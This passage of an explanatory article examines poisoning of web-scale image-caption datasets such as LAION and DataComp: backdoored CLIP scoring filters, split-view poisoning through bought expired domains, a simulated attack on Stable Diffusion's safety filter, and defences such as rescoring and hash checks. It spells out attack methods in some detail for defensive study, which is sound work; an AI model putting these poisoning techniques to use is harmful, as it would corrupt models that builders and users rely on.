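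The two scorers need to have separate training data and separate starting weights. Fang and colleagues' best scorer was initialized from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so those two are not independent. Two models trained on LAION may have learned from the same poisoned pairs even if they share no weights.

The most direct remedy is to train the scorer on carefully checked data, and the noise experiment suggests that this also makes it a better filter. Fang and colleagues had 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, so this is possible at scale, but their dataset is not public. Human checkers should catch a photo of a deer captioned as a truck, but they would probably approve an accurately captioned photo of a school bus with a small sticker on it. Enough photos like that could still give the scorer a backdoor.

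Checking a finished scorer for backdoors is difficult without knowing what to look for. Huang and colleagues could search for the cake pattern because they had the caption. A builder without the caption would have to repeat the search for thousands of possible captions. The shark results show that some of those searches would turn up a fairly effective pattern even where nobody suspects a backdoor.

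It may be easier to score the same pool with two models and look for subjects on which their scores repeatedly differ. If one model had learned the banana backdoor and the other had not, the pairs that only the first scored highly should include an unusual number of banana captions on pictures of other things. Harmless differences, such as one model being better at reading printed words, would also make scores differ on particular subjects, so a person would still have to look at the pictures.

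## Images replaced after they were scored

A CLIP score, even from a clean scorer, describes only the image the scorer processed. LAION and DataComp publish links and captions instead of images, so each user has to download the images again, often years later. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of DataComp's CommonPool, notes that anyone who wants the dataset must scrape the web for it. Gadre and colleagues downloaded their copies of the images between December 2022 and March 2023, and warn that the files behind the links may have changed since then.

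Let $x_i$ be the image behind a link when the project scored it, $x_i'$ the image there when a user downloads it, and $y_i$ the caption. The filter keeps the pair if

$$s(x_i,y_i)\ge\theta$$

but the model trains on $x_i'$ and $y_i$. If someone has replaced the image, the score says nothing about the pair that reaches training.

### Buying expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning. If the owner of a web domain lets its registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and put any file at the old image addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new file, while people with older copies are unaffected. The caption stays the same because it is part of the published list.

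The team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. According to the paper's text, $1,000 per dataset would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images, but the minimum shares in its table are lower, from 0.01 to 0.61 percent. The next table converts the minimum shares for five of the datasets to numbers of images.

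| Dataset | Released | Minimum share for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| CC12M | 2021 | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| LAION-5B, English | 2022 | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 750,000 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, because more of their domains have expired and an attacker can buy a larger share. But if an attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, as earlier experiments suggest, the large recent datasets are more vulnerable. COYO-700M was vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

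To find out whether people still download these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 apparent downloads over six months, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

### A poisoned copy of LAION-400M

The team then simulated the attack in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ordinary pictures and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on domains for sale. They replaced those images with copies of the picture chosen for that label, so that a model would learn to associate that picture with the label.

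A second attack targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, which blocks images whose CLIP vectors are too close to those of certain sexual concepts. The team chose ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images whose captions LAION had labeled unsafe. For each type of attack, the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

A single ViT-B/32 model, trained on the altered dataset with all 20 targets poisoned at once, gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures in the first attack. In the second, the safety filter would have blocked nine of the ten. Each target's 1,000 poisoned images made up 0.00025 percent of the data.

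This is much stronger evidence about large datasets than Carlini and Terzis's experiments on 3 million pairs. It shows that 1,000 mismatched pairs can be enough among 400 million, and that the attacker doesn't have to write the captions. It doesn't show whether a few hundred would be enough, because the team trained only one model, with 1,000 mismatched pairs.

### Why the original cutoff has no effect

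Every poison in this experiment would have passed LAION's cutoff of 0.3, because LAION had scored the original image. A stricter cutoff applied to the stored scores would not reliably help either. The captions and links are public, so an attacker could score the original pairs before the domains expire, or look up the scores that DataComp publishes, and choose only pairs that scored well. The filter would then remove none of the replaced images, which is worse than discarding pairs at random.

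An attacker who owns a website from the start can also choose the caption. They could post a real photo of a truck with the caption "a red pickup truck on a farm road", wait until a dataset includes the link, and then replace the photo with one of a deer. The original pair passed the filter, but people who download the dataset after the swap get a poisoned pair with a mismatched caption. This takes longer than buying a domain, and the attacker can't be sure that a crawl will include the page.

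### Scoring the images again

A builder can run the CLIP filter again on the downloaded images. This should work well against the attack the team simulated, because that attack pairs one picture with many captions about something else. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a CLIP-score filter caught every poison in an attack of the same kind. At the 89 percent recall from the Nightshade test, 110 of 1,000 replaced images would remain, and nobody has tested whether that is enough to poison a dataset of this size.

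The repeated pictures would also be easy to find by checking for duplicates. Gadre and colleagues tried removing near-duplicate images from their pool of 128 million pairs, keeping the copy with the highest CLIP score. Adding light duplicate removal to a similarity cutoff left accuracy about the same. A builder who removed duplicates after downloading the images could reduce 1,000 copies to one or a few. A backdoor attack that puts a trigger on many different pictures would be harder to find this way.

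An attacker who expects the images to be scored again can choose replacements that match the captions. If a domain once hosted photos of school buses, the attacker could put back the same photos with a small checkerboard sticker added. If it hosted photos of cars, the attacker could alter them with Nightshade. Being unable to change the captions hardly hinders these attacks, because the attacker wants accurate captions anyway.

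Harmless changes usually affect a new score less, since CLIP can still match a resized photo of a beach to a caption about a beach. But many pairs score close to the cutoff. In DataComp's pool, half of the pairs that pass LAION-400M's cutoff do so by less than 0.025. A change that lowered every score by 0.01 would push roughly a fifth of the passing pairs below the cutoff. DataComp's download software blurs faces by default, which could shift some scores. A builder who only wants to catch replaced images could use a lower cutoff for the second check.

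The second check would also remove many accidental mismatches. Carlini and colleagues found one former CC3M domain whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image request. If a link is dead, the download fails and the software skips the pair, but an advertisement or a notice that the image is gone downloads as a valid image and goes into training with the old caption. An advertisement repeated with hundreds of unrelated captions probably has little effect on a model. If the domain once belonged to a shoe shop, however, the model might learn to associate the advertisement with shoes, just as it would in a deliberate attack on a single image.

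### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. If the dataset's publisher lists the hash of each original image, a user can hash each downloaded file and discard those that don't match. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because it detects every replacement made after the publisher computed the hash, including one that fits the caption.

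A hash check also rejects harmless changes. The team still had the original CC3M images from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A hash check would have discarded 62 percent of the available images. Nearly all of these were presumably harmless, because websites often resize, crop or compress their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions.

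| Change to the image | Stored CLIP score | New CLIP score | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture in its place | Keeps it | Usually drops it | Drops it |
| Different picture that fits the caption | Keeps it | Usually keeps it | Drops it |
| Nightshade alteration | Keeps it | Often keeps it | Drops it |
| Harmless resizing or compression | Keeps it | Usually keeps it | Drops it |
| None, but the caption was always false | Usually drops it | Usually drops it | Keeps it |

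As the last row shows, a hash check can't replace the similarity cutoff.

A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M provides, changes little when a picture is resized or compressed, so it would keep more good images. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original. Users could instead compare a new image's CLIP vector with the original's, which DataComp publishes. This would detect many replacements that fit the caption, such as a different bus, but probably not a small sticker on the same bus. The vectors for the full pool also take up 75 terabytes, according to DataComp's instructions, compared with 450 terabytes for the images.

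Checking a cryptographic hash takes less computation than calculating a new CLIP score, though both are practical. At the speed LAION reported for ViT-B/32, one GPU could score LAION-400M's 413 million pairs in about 2.7 days. *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the most widely used program for downloading these datasets, takes 3.5 days to download the pairs on one machine. The program already hashes each file by default, so comparing that hash with a published one adds almost no work.

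The larger drawback of hash checks is the lost data. This may matter less for a huge pool, since training on a random tenth of DataComp's 1.28 billion pairs gave only slightly lower accuracy than training on all of them. But the images that websites leave unchanged are not a random sample, and losing most of a dataset as small as CC3M would reduce accuracy more.

A compromise is to keep the images whose hashes match and compute new scores only for the rest. For CC3M, that would mean rescoring 1.8 million images and keeping those that still fit their captions. This would keep most images with harmless changes, but also replacements that the attacker had matched to the captions.

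### When the publisher computed the hash

A matching hash proves only that the image hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, which may have been after the publisher scored it. Carlini and colleagues note that the original image files for LAION-400M were not saved, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker replaced an image before that download, the published hash would match the poisoned image.

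Many images may have changed after they were scored. The researchers compared LAION's original CLIP vectors with vectors from their own downloads, and counted an image as modified if the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.99. By April 2022, five months after the dataset's release, they counted 175 million modified images, about 43 percent of the dataset. Some of these differences may come from how the two teams processed the files, and the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains.

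LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but computed hashes for it in early 2023, in response to the split-view study. If it hashed a new download, the hashes can't reveal images that were replaced between scoring and hashing. A publisher can avoid this problem by scoring and hashing the same files. DataComp's pipeline did this, scoring the images it had downloaded and publishing their SHA-256 hashes with the scores.

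### Hashes and download tools today

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets had cryptographic hashes, and most programs for downloading those two ignored the hashes. After the team contacted the publishers, CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes. According to Heise's news report *RE-LAION-5B*, the revised dataset's files contain a hash for each image next to its link. LAION says that these hashes, which use the older MD5 method, prevent unknown images from entering a training set.

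The download program *img2dataset* has no option to compute new CLIP scores. It can discard files whose hashes don't match, but this option is off by default, and the documentation warns that it also rejects good images that websites have slightly changed. The default probably affects many users. Seventy-seven percent of the traffic to the domains that Carlini's team bought carried a label for Firefox 72, a browser version from 2020. *img2dataset* attaches the same label to its requests, so the team concluded that most of this traffic very likely came from it.

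Under DataComp's instructions, users download the images with the same program and then choose pairs by their stored scores. The instructions don't include a hash check or a step to rescore the images. A separate program, mlfoundations' *dataset2metadata*, can compute CLIP scores from images already downloaded, but users have to run it as an extra step.

People who downloaded a dataset without checking its hashes may still be able to check them. *img2dataset* normally saves the SHA-256 hash of each original file, before any resizing, so a user can compare the saved hashes with DataComp's published ones without downloading the images again. If a dataset provides only MD5 hashes, the user must have selected MD5 before the download.

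These checks still matter for new downloads. In June 2026, LAION's page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B showed 4,269 downloads of the list in the previous month. Many of those users may never have fetched the images, but anyone who did received whatever the websites were serving in 2026, with CLIP scores from 2022 or earlier.
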